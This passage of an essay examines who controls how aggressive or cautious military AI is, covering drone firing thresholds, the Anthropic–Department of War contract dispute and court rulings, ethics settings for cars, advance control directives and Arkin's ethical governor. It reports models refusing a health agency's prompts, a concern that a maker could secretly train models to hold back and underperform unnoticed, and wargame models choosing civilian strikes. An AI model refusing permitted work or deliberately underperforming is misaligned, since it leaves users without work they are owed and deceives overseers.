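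The choice of model also helps set how aggressive or cautious a system is. In Drinkall's 90 simulated conflicts, Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.9. An official who picked between the two on price or speed would also be choosing between those tendencies, with civilians near the fighting bearing the risk. Instructing the models to obey the law of war would not necessarily remove the difference.

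None of these experiments included an officer who could read the advice and reject it. An officer would probably notice a sudden call for a nuclear strike, but would find it harder to notice a steady preference for the more forceful of two ordinary options. A test that counts only nuclear launches would also miss that preference.

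## Who makes the choice: companies, ministries and commanders

The official who chooses a language model is only one of several people who shape how it behaves, and the same is true of the commander who sets a drone's threshold. The commander of the drone over the road set it to hold fire below 95 per cent, and may well think that this number determines how careful the drone will be.

By then, several other people had shaped the drone's caution. An engineer at the manufacturer decided how heavily training would penalise a mistaken identification, which affects how high a score the software gives a half-hidden truck. The company decided when the software was ready to sell and what buyers could use it for. The ministry wrote the contract, tested the drone and set limits on how far commanders may move the threshold. The operator then launches the drone and can recall it while the radio link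 holds.

| Person or body | Knows best | Can change | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | How training scored mistakes | Reward function, training examples | Where the army will fly the drone |
| Company | How the finished software behaved in its own tests | The next version, the terms of use, whether to sell | Orders and results in the field |
| Ministry | The planned missions and the rival products | Contract, acceptance tests, permitted range of thresholds | How training produced the behaviour |
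| Commander | The enemy, the ground, the civilians nearby | Threshold within the range, area, hours | What a software update did to the scores |
| Operator | The picture on the screen at that moment | Launch, veto, recall | Why the software is confident |

No company, ministry or commander controls the drone's caution alone. Suppose the software gives the truck under the trees a confidence score of 0.90, below the commander's threshold for firing, so the drone waits. The company then retrains the software, and the new version scores the same truck at 0.96, above the threshold. The drone now fires, although neither the commander's threshold nor the ministry's contract has changed. This is an improvement if the new version is more accurate, but if it only gives higher scores, the company has made the drone more aggressive, perhaps without knowing it.

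### Contract terms and trained dispositions

The fullest public test of who gets to choose is the dispute between Anthropic, the American maker of the language model Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Department had Claude Gov, a set of versions made for national security work.

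In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes three layers of protection on the public version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, separate software monitors for harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and users accept a policy that rules out certain applications. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and it can't block anything. The usage policy rests only on the Department's promise, because Anthropic can't technically enforce it or read the Department's prompts.

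If an officer breaks a promise in the contract, the model works as before. But training affects every answer, whatever the contract allows. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the public version of Claude, found that the model refused some of its prompts. Those refusals came from the product, so Anthropic and its partners had to change what the agency was using.

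A ministry that removes every usage restriction still gets the model's trained tendencies. Keeping the restrictions doesn't determine how forceful the model's advice will be in the work the company permits, which for Claude Gov included analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

### The January strategy and Anthropic's two refusals

In an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed his department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and ordered benchmarks of objectivity for choosing between products.

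Objectivity can't settle how aggressive a model should be. One model may truthfully report that a truck is 80 per cent likely to be a launcher and recommend firing, while another reports the same figure and recommends waiting. Both would pass a benchmark of truthfulness, because neither recommendation is a false statement. A ministry can't avoid the problem by buying an untuned model, either. In the wargame that Elbaum and Panter summarised, the one model without human-feedback training escalated most.

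Hegseth told staff to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means the fit between what a model does and what people want from it. Governments routinely make such judgements about the risks of weapons, but an engineer couldn't use this one to decide whether a drone should fire at 75 per cent confidence or at 95.

Negotiations with Anthropic had begun in autumn 2025, when the Department told the company to remove all its restrictions before a wider deployment. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

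Anthropic gave different reasons for the two refusals. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, Anthropic's main point was that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. A buyer can test whether a model is reliable, and a good enough model would remove the first objection, but even a perfect one would not resolve the objection to what the law allows. Anthropic blurred this difference by also arguing that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

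At a 24 February meeting, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

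Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, accused Anthropic of wanting a role in approving operations. He said its leaders had told him in December that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander who had to make that call during an attack would have good reason to complain. But Lin treated the remark as an offer to allow exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about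 Claude's use in an operation, though Amodei had since told the Department that the company did not object to it.

### Two courts on the same refusal

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The law behind the designation before her covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that this law is aimed at covert acts, not "overt, public positions regarding contract terms". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Department remained free to choose another supplier.

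The technical findings are the most relevant to who controls a model's disposition. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. According to evidence the government didn't rebut, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it. A deployed model also doesn't change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers test before use. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update.

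The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the other designation and reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling two to one for the Department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the majority's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is necessary. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and the Department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions.

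Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it requires deception, so it does not cover openly insisting on agreed restrictions. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority was right that a maker can alter a disposition through training, as the retrained drone shows. But so can every other company that supplies a model, and Lin noted the government's concession that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed in that it objected to two uses. The Department could reasonably worry that a company with such objections might train later models to be reluctant, especially since a reluctant model may do poor work without anyone noticing. That worry justifies testing for reluctance and, if it persists,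 buying elsewhere. It is harder to say whether the worry justifies a label that also keeps contractors from using Claude in their work for the Department, and the two courts answered that question under different statutes.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains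 in force while the request is pending.

### The June directive and the other suppliers

Hours after the Department broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department. Amodei reportedly told staff that the "safety layer" in that deal was "safety theater". In May the Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Each replacement has its own trained tendencies, so a ministry that gets the contract terms it wants still has to find out how the model behaves.

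President Trump signed a further directive in June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says that no company or other body may "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval. Agencies must bring in models from several suppliers, and the Secretary must issue a new directive on autonomy in weapon systems.

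The approval rule would help by stopping a company from changing the drone's caution without the ministry's knowledge. But approval means little if the officials who give it don't know how the new version behaves. The January strategy gives them little time to find out, because its goal is to have new models in service within 30 days of public release. The rule could also delay a company's fix for a dangerous fault.

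### Elected governments

A government has a strong claim to decide how much risk its forces run and impose, because voters can remove it and courts can review what it does. The appeals court's majority wrote that the President and the Secretary of War "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but if it reserves control over lawful uses of something the military depends on, commanders can't be sure what capabilities they have.

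The people most at risk from a drone's threshold usually live in another country and have no vote in the matter, which is an objection to letting the government set it. But they don't elect the boards of technology companies either, and treaties bind the government directly.

A more serious objection is that "any lawful use" doesn't specify how cautious a system should be. The law may permit both firing at 75 per cent confidence and waiting until 95. If a ministry insists on its authority but specifies no figure, it leaves the choice to the engineers it meant to overrule. The reply is that this counts only against ministries that neglect their authority, since a ministry could write the disposition it wants into the contract, test for it and defend it before a legislature.

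Not every act by an official with authority over military decisions is a military judgement. Tuli (2026) argues in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* that courts should distinguish genuine national security judgements from pretexts. Former service secretaries and former senior national security officials filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeal, so deferring to military experience would not have settled the case by itself.

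### Makers

As part of Anthropic's case, Amodei told the Department that the company's proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their unusual cases and failures. Jensen and colleagues provide some independent support, having found that models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. A developer that knows its product does this has good reason to warn a buyer against letting it choose targets on its own.

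But a developer's knowledge is incomplete. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude but can't see what the Department asks it, and the Department, which knows its own missions, doesn't know how the training produced Claude's behaviour. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. If the maker can't fully explain its model either, its expertise supports a strong duty to disclose what it has found much better than it supports a right to decide.

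The case also rests on conscience. People generally accept that a person may decline to help with a killing they think wrong, even a lawful one, and a company's staff don't lose that freedom by working together. The main objection is that a refusal by the maker of an essential system effectively lets unelected people veto national defence.

How much a company's refusal constrains the Department depends on the market. When eight other companies are willing to supply it, the Department loses some quality and some months. If only one company could make a good enough model, its refusal would be much closer to a veto, and the argument for compelling it would be stronger. Companies are also less free to refuse if the state punishes those that do, as Henderson argued about Anthropic's successor. A maker has a good claim to stay out on grounds of conscience, but that doesn't entitle it to sell a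 model while secretly training it to hold back.

### Commanders

The commander knows things that the ministry and the company could not have known when they signed the contract. For example, a road may be full of families on market day and empty at night, or a launcher may be about to fire on a town. A threshold the ministry fixed two years earlier will be too aggressive or too cautious in some situations.

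Commanders feel pressure that distorts their judgement, such as the demand for more targets that one officer described to +972 Magazine. They may also have only a vague idea of what a setting does, especially if the display just labels it "cautious" or "balanced".

Both problems have partial remedies. A ministry can set limits within which the commander may move the threshold, and require a senior officer's approval and a written reason for going outside them. The display can show the exchange rate between wrongful and correct strikes instead of a label. These remedies work for a threshold but less well for a learned policy, where perhaps no one knows which control, if any, corresponds to the caution the commander wants.

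### Agents that copy and tools with limits

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways of building an AI agent. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's risk attitude. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude that its developer fixes, or limits to a range, to get good results for everyone affected.

DARPA's triage researchers worked on something close to a proxy, a machine that decides as its user would, when they matched machines' decisions to those of individual medics. It isn't obvious who the user of a weapon is, because the operator, the commander and the ministry all use the drone, and copying the preferences of one overrides those of the others.

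Suppose three commanders agree that a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, but differ in their attitudes to risk. A proxy for the first, who is neutral about risk, would fire when the probability that the strike is correct exceeds 0.90. The second is averse to risk and squares the probability of the better outcome, which raises the threshold to about 0.95. The third is attracted to risk and takes the square root, which lowers it to 0.81. At 0.81, about 19 in 100 borderline targets would be wrong, compared with 10 in 100 for the neutral commander. A tool with a minimum threshold of 0.90 would raise the third commander's threshold to 0.90 and leave the other two unchanged.

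A system choosing for a diner can copy the diner's attitude to risk because the diner bears any disappointment. A commander who is willing to lose a drone similarly bears that loss, at least if no troops are relying on the drone, so the system can act as the commander's proxy when the risk is to the machine. But the people in a truck bear the risk of its being hit by mistake, and the commander's attitude to risk shouldn't decide how much of it they face. A minimum level of caution that the commander can raise but not lower fits that difference, though someone still has to set it. Clatterbuck and colleagues' term "developer" is also too narrow for an army, since a ministry could set the range of allowed settings and require the company to build it in.

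A minimum threshold can also cause harm. If the drone is defending a town against rockets, too high a threshold leaves the residents exposed, and they didn't choose the commander's caution either. The range therefore needs to vary with the mission, within the limits of the legal rule on doubt.

### Ethics settings in driverless cars

Philosophers and lawyers had a similar argument about cars. In *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015), Jason Millar discusses a car that approaches a narrow tunnel as a child falls into its path. It can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar compares this decision to one about medical treatment, where patients decide what happens to their own bodies. In his view, an engineer who makes the choice for the passenger is being paternalistic, like a doctor who doesn't ask for consent.

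In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) proposed a device based on this idea. The passenger turns a dial that runs from altruism, which prioritizes other people's lives, through impartiality to egoism, which prioritizes the passenger's. The car weighs the expected harms accordingly. One attraction is that the passenger can be held responsible for the choice, whereas in a preprogrammed car the manufacturer makes it.

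Gogoll and Müller (2017) object in *Autonomous Cars* that letting passengers choose their own settings would leave everyone worse off. If an egoistic setting lowers a passenger's own risk by one unit but raises the total risk to other people by three, each passenger has a reason to choose it. When all do, each passenger's risk falls by one unit because of their own car but rises by three, on average, because of everyone else's. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which sensible individual choices produce a result that nobody wants. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose one setting that minimises overall harm, and that people would have reason to accept it out of self-interest.

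Defenders of the knob can reply that a uniform setting ignores real moral disagreement, and that some passengers would choose altruism if allowed. This reply is weak because altruistic passengers would still have to share the road with egoists. It is stronger when the choice affects only the person making it, so Millar's comparison with medicine works best for a passenger's decision to sacrifice their own life.

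The argument for a mandatory setting also applies in war among units of the same army. These units share roads and airspace, and each might prefer drones that protect it at the expense of neighboring units. A common setting would protect them all, and their headquarters can impose one.

The comparison with self-driving cars doesn't hold for an army and the people its drones fly over. Drivers are pedestrians on other days, so they benefit from a rule that protects pedestrians. Farmers near the front never launch the drones that watch them, so they gain nothing from an agreement among the people who do. No government has the authority to make both armies adopt the same threshold. Millar's argument for letting passengers choose a car's settings rests on control over one's own life, so it doesn't give a commander, who isn't a passenger, the right to choose a drone's settings.

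Autonomous cars and armed drones also have different purposes. A carmaker tries to prevent every death, and the car's setting matters only when prevention has failed. An army sends an armed drone to destroy certain people and objects, which the law permits while forbidding attacks on others. A drone set to minimise deaths impartially would hardly ever fire, and a setting that let the user decide whose lives count would permit attacks that the principle of distinction prohibits.

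### Advance control directives

A commander's knowledge of the situation is most valuable when an autonomous system encounters a possible target, but by then there may be no time to consult anyone. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders write an advance control directive before deployment, authorising what the system may do in circumstances they have thought through. This resembles an advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would accept or refuse if they later can't speak for themselves. Devitt's proposal covers engagements that are too fast for people to follow and also very slow ones, such as a watch lasting weeks, in which nobody could stay alert.

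A directive for the patient drone might allow it to attack a launcher on a particular road between dusk and dawn, if it has identified the launcher with at least 95 per cent confidence. If anyone is on foot within 200 metres, the drone must send the picture to the operator. If the link fails, it must keep watching and not attack. The authority to attack ends after twelve hours, or earlier if refugees start using the road. The commander, a lawyer and someone who understands the software would argue over each line beforehand, while there is time to do so.

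This makes explicit a choice that would otherwise be hidden in a default, and lets the commander adapt the ministry's range to a particular place. It also leaves a record for anyone who later has to assign blame.

Unlike a patient writing an advance care directive about their own body, a commander authorises harm to other people, so the commander's directive can't draw its legitimacy from consent. Its legitimacy has to come from the commander's lawful authority and the care taken in writing it. Advance care directives also often fail because the patient develops an illness they didn't foresee. Similarly, a commander who didn't foresee a school bus parked beside the launcher will have written nothing about it, so the directive needs an instruction for unforeseen cases. The safest is usually to hold fire and ask.

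A directive also works only as far as the machine follows it. Software can enforce a time limit, a boundary or a score threshold, but telling a language model to be careful near civilians only adds one more influence to those from its training. The earlier experiments showed that a model's choices can shift considerably with the wording or even the language of a prompt. Commanders can write a good directive for such a model only if its maker has told them how it behaves under the conditions they expect, and if the ministry's contract requires the maker to do so.

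## How aggressive or cautious a machine may be

The people a ministry authorizes to set a drone's firing threshold must choose a figure and defend it. According to one influential argument, a machine should meet a higher standard of certainty before firing than a soldier, because the machine has no life to lose.

### The soldier's reason to fire

Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint and ignores the signal to stop. If it carries a bomb, a soldier who waits to be sure may die, so most people would forgive the soldier for firing while still in some doubt. If a robot guards the checkpoint and nobody is near it, the army may lose only the robot by waiting. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin listed this ability to wait first among six reasons why autonomous robots might one day treat civilians better than soldiers do.

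In the threshold formula, the soldier's own survival adds to the benefit of a correct shot. Suppose that a wrongful killing counts as the loss of one life, that stopping a real attacker has a military value of a tenth of a life, and that a soldier who doesn't shoot a real attacker has an even chance of dying. The soldier's threshold is then about 63 per cent and the robot's about 91 per cent. Other values would change these figures, but the robot's threshold would still be higher as long as nobody else is in danger.

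The argument assumes that designers leave self-preservation out. A robot that lost points in training for exposing itself to fire, as Lockheed's air combat agents did, would again have a reason to shoot early.

Arkin also counts a machine's freedom from fear and anger as an advantage. He cites a 2006 US military survey in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking noncombatants. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. But he also cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, of whom only 15 per cent had fired at the enemy, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians dispute that figure. If it is even roughly right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill, and a machine would lack that restraint unless someone designed it in.

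Fear doesn't explain every mistaken shot. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, but it fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. A robot with the same reports might have rated the target more than 95 per cent likely to be hostile and fired too. Being more cautious when in doubt prevents mistakes only if the shooter has doubts. Ramos thinks that software that flags contradictions might have helped, but would not let a machine make the decision to fire in close ground combat.

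### When holding fire costs lives

If a robot guards a barracks full of sleeping soldiers, waiting to fire may get them killed. Defending other people can justify firing despite doubt, for a human guard or a machine. A human guard's own life also counts, but only the danger to the people it protects can justify a robot's shot. A robot can also take risks that nobody should demand of a person, such as driving into the path of an approaching car. It should therefore fire despite doubt only when warning, waiting or putting itself in the way would leave those people unprotected.

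Losing a machine can also lead to deaths later, because a drone shot down today can't warn tomorrow's convoy. If a drone prevents one death in every hundred missions and would fly twenty more before it could be replaced, losing it leads to 0.2 more deaths on average. That is a reason to protect the drone, but it nearly disappears if the army keeps a spare. The legal philosopher David Luban, in *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011), rejects the claim that soldiers count for more than civilians because they are "military assets" as well as human beings. He objects that this adds the soldiers' usefulness to their worth but ignores everyone else's usefulness. Counting a drone's usefulness is fair, since a drone has no other worth, but the ministry would also have to count the people whom the victims of a mistaken strike would have saved, such as an ambulance driver's future patients.

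An enemy may exploit a machine's restraint. If fighters learn that a drone never attacks when people on foot are within 200 metres, they can park their launchers beside a bus stop. They can exploit human restraint in the same way, but an army's drones may all run the same software, so a trick that works on one works on all of them until somebody changes it. Similarly, in Payne's nuclear crisis games, opponents learned that they could pressure GPT-5.2.

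Lowering the threshold in response would shift the risk to the people at the bus stop, who did not choose to shield a launcher. The army can instead keep the exact settings secret, vary the drone's routes and angles, or accept that the enemy will sometimes destroy a drone by trickery, a loss it can bear more easily than the loss of a crew. These responses are not enough if the launcher is about to fire on a town. The danger to the townspeople is then a reason to accept more risk to the bystanders, within the limits of proportionality, but protecting the drone is still not a reason to do so.

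### How much risk soldiers should take for civilians

Philosophers were arguing about whether soldiers' or civilians' safety comes first long before armies could send machines. Michael Walzer, who writes on the ethics of war, discusses Frank Richards, a British soldier of the First World War who had orders to throw grenades into French cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first in case civilians were inside, although any Germans could then have come out shooting. Walzer thinks a good soldier should do this.

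Luban adds invented odds. If Germans occupied one cellar in ten, and warning them gave Richards an even chance of injury, each warning carried a 5 per cent risk for him. Without a warning, any civilians inside were certain to be killed or injured. Luban calls the ratio between these risks the "risk transfer ratio", which here is 20 to 1 (or 18 to 1 after allowing for the one cellar in ten without civilians). Soldiers who shift that much risk onto others to avoid so little for themselves treat the others' lives as worth far less than their own. The size of the soldier's risk matters too. Luban would call the warning heroic if it carried a 50 per cent chance of injury, but thinks that 5 per cent may not be too much to ask.

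In 2005, the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin proposed a different order of priorities, in which an army puts its own state's civilians first, then its soldiers, and then civilians in territory that the state doesn't effectively control. Their *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016) bases this order on what a state owes a soldier, who is also a citizen and often a conscript. If a soldier asks what justifies the danger of a mission, the state must have a compelling answer, such as defending the country. In their view, the state has no such justification for the added danger of separating terrorists from their neighbours once it has warned the neighbours and most have left. They still require proportionality and efforts to spare civilians, and cite more than 150,000 telephone warnings during Israel's 2008–09 operation in Gaza.

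Avishai Margalit and Walzer opposed this ranking in the New York Review of Books in 2009. In their example, as Luban recounts it, Hezbollah fighters seize a kibbutz and the Israeli army has to retake it. The civilians inside might be Israelis, visiting American supporters of Israel, American protesters against Israel, or Lebanese villagers whom the fighters brought along as shields. Margalit and Walzer argue that the soldiers must accept the same risks in every version. Kasher and Yadlin objected that a kibbutz is under Israel's effective control. Margalit and Walzer replied that an army doesn't control a place it has to attack. They don't claim that a state owes foreigners everything it owes citizens, such as health care. *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality* states their view as a test in which a commander weighs the expected harm as if the endangered civilians were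 fellow citizens.

Luban agrees about nationality but starts from the equal worth of all lives, including soldiers' lives. Soldiers have a special duty to protect their own people from the enemy, but they owe everyone the same care not to kill by accident, just as tourists must drive as carefully abroad as at home. Luban thinks soldiers should bear somewhat more than an equal share of the risk, because their weapons create the danger and because accepting risk is part of their profession.

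These arguments are about soldiers, but their reasons can be applied to an uncrewed system.

| Position | Soldier or foreign civilian | Machine on which nobody depends | Machine guarding soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasher and Yadlin | The soldier comes first, within proportionality | The civilian comes first, because the machine is not a citizen | The soldiers come first |
| Margalit and Walzer | The soldier accepts some risk for the civilian | The army accepts the loss of the machine | The soldiers still accept some risk |
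| Luban | Both lives count equally, and the soldier accepts somewhat more of the risk | No added danger to a civilian is justified to save the machine | Compare the danger to each person |

All three positions therefore favour the civilian over an unaccompanied machine. Kasher and Yadlin's case for protecting the soldier depends on the soldier being able to ask the state to justify the danger, which a drone can't do. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO pilots bombed from high altitude to avoid anti-aircraft fire, which reportedly made the bombing less precise and led to civilian deaths. An uncrewed aircraft could fly low without risking a pilot. An owner who objected to the price of lost aircraft would have to say how much money a civilian's life is worth.

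Kasher and Yadlin also object to efforts to spare civilians that undermine the mission, even when no soldier is at risk. A warning removes the element of surprise, and a drone that moves closer for a better look may never reach its target. Margalit and Walzer want soldiers to accept risk to prove that they mean to avoid killing civilians, but an operator far from the fighting accepts none. The army would have to show its care in other ways, by accepting the loss of machines, working more slowly and letting some targets go.

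### Arkin's governor and its "guilt"

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes two components that Arkin's team designed to restrain an armed robot. The US Army Research Office funded the work.

The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. In one simulation, a drone with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers found one at a funeral. The software proposed an attack, as it did for every enemy it identified. The governor turned the sensor data and mission orders into simple statements, for example that the target was inside the permitted zone and close to a cultural landmark. After confirming that the identification was certain enough, it compared the statements with prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as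 a protected landmark, and it reported that reason.

If no prohibition had applied, the governor would have checked whether the rules of engagement required an attack. It is cautious by design, because it holds fire when the rules permit an attack but don't require one. When an attack is required, it searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release points for the combination that best balances destroying the target against harm to civilians. If even the best combination would do too much harm relative to the target's importance, it blocks the attack. In another of the team's simulations, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi.

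After an attack, the ethical adaptor updates a running total that the team calls guilt, though the robot feels nothing. The total rises when operators criticise the robot or when the damage is significantly worse than the robot predicted. The adaptor multiplies each kind of harm by a weight and adds the results.

| Harm | Weight in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Each friendly casualty | Infinite |
| Each civilian casualty | 1 |
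| Each step by which civilian casualties exceed what the target's importance allows | 50 |
| Each step by which damage to civilian buildings exceeds it | 25 |

It then multiplies the sum by 1 for a mission of low importance, 0.75 for medium or 0.5 for high. In the simulation, a robot helicopter on a mission of medium importance dropped a guided bomb, expecting no civilian harm. The bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building, so the guilt was

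0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

Each class of weapon has its own guilt limit, with the lowest limits for the most destructive weapons. When guilt reached 57.75, the adaptor switched off the bombs, and the helicopter continued with missiles. A second attack killed more civilians and raised guilt to the maximum of 100, so the adaptor switched off every weapon. The helicopter could still fly reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission, so the restrictions only tighten, unless an operator takes responsibility for overriding them.

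Arkin and colleagues state that the weights are arbitrary placeholders, but they still illustrate how easily a formula can contain a moral position that nobody has defended. One friendly casualty disarms the robot at once, while civilian deaths within the allowance add only 0.75 each on this mission, so it would take 134 of them to disarm it. The weights favour one's own side far more than Kasher and Yadlin's argument would support. Importance can also count twice, because an important target raises the number of permitted deaths and an important mission reduces the guilt for deaths beyond that number.

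The adaptor is also a weak source of caution because it takes away the larger weapons but doesn't make the robot require more certainty, or rely less on its own predictions, before the next attack. In the simulation, the helicopter underestimated the harm twice. Arkin and colleagues reply that a robot that can give up its weapons after causing unexpected harm is better than one that can't. That is true as long as nobody relies on the robot for protection.

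The team demonstrated both components only in simulation. The design relied on accurate target identification, which Arkin and colleagues said was then beyond the technology in most situations. They had not built the part that would learn new prohibitions from a mission's mistakes. They also had no model of compassion. They acknowledged that some people would consider this a serious omission, but argued that the laws of war already contain much of what compassion requires. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such a project and "get little or no feedback", and he didn't know whether the Pentagon meant to use it.

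### Courage and judgement

Virtue ethics, which starts from good character instead of rules or results, gives a reason to doubt any fixed setting, because on this view no level of boldness fixed in advance is a virtue. Aristotle placed courage between cowardice and recklessness, and held that finding the right point takes practical wisdom about the situation. A readiness to attack that is reckless on a market street may be timid when a launcher is about to fire on a town.

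The Oxford theologian Nigel Biggar, in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), argues that no number in a weapon's software could guarantee that its attacks are proportionate. How much danger to civilians is proportionate depends on the importance of the target, whether the army has a safer way to attack it, and the political consequences of the deaths. These change constantly, and nobody can predict every combination. Biggar's example of prudent human judgement is Horatio Nelson, who broke the letter of an admiral's orders in a 1797 battle to serve their purpose. When one of the admiral's captains complained about Nelson, the admiral is said to have promised to forgive that captain too for any such breach.

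Biggar relied on a 2018 account in which machines can't step outside their instructions. That premise is weaker now that agents built on language models can interpret an order and rearrange its parts. But a model's advice isn't evidence of prudence if it changes when someone repeats the question. Close combat also often requires judging what a person's actions mean, as in Ramos's example of a figure in an upstairs window who may be hanging out laundry or preparing to fire.

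Defenders of fixed settings can reply that commanders have always directed units by general guidance. Air defence crews, for instance, may have orders to fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly, only at what they have identified as hostile, or only in self-defence. A commander chooses among these orders for a sector and a period, without knowing which aircraft will appear. Such an order can be prudent, and so can a drone's setting if someone chooses it for a particular place and withdraws it when conditions change.

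A crew under the most permissive order can still hold fire if it sees what looks like an airliner, even if nobody mentioned airliners. Crews sometimes fail at this. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, partly, in Arkin's view, because people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Still, commanders assume that someone will notice when their orders don't fit the situation, and a drone may have no way to notice. Its aggressiveness setting therefore has to cover more cases than an order to a crew, and should expire sooner.

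If a setting can be prudent, the prudence belongs to the people who choose and revise it. This is compatible with Biggar's conclusion that a grave enough threat could justify launching even a fully autonomous weapon, but only if those who decide have faced the worst case and judged it worth risking.

### Payne's rules for "warbots"

According to Emma Salisbury's review *Warbots* (2021), Kenneth Payne proposed three general rules in *I, Warbot* (2021), a book on AI in war. A warbot should kill only those its user wants it to kill, and as humanely as possible. It should understand the user's intentions and work creatively to achieve them. It should also protect the people on the user's side and sacrifice itself to do so, but not at the expense of the mission.

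Payne and Arkin both put the machine's survival last, but they differ over initiative. Payne wants a machine that looks for ways to carry out its user's intentions, while Arkin's governor holds fire unless the rules require an attack. Salisbury points out that commanders often do better when units can adapt without asking permission, and reports that Payne acknowledges a tension between efficiency and creativity.

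These rules don't mention foreign civilians. They protect civilians from deliberate attack if the user doesn't want them dead, but they don't limit how many bystanders the user may accept killing, or how far the machine may endanger them to protect its own side. A user who did want civilians dead would break none of the rules. Payne's rules therefore need the law of war alongside them, and they do not settle the dispute between Luban on one side and Kasher and Yadlin on the other.

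### What happens to the judgement itself

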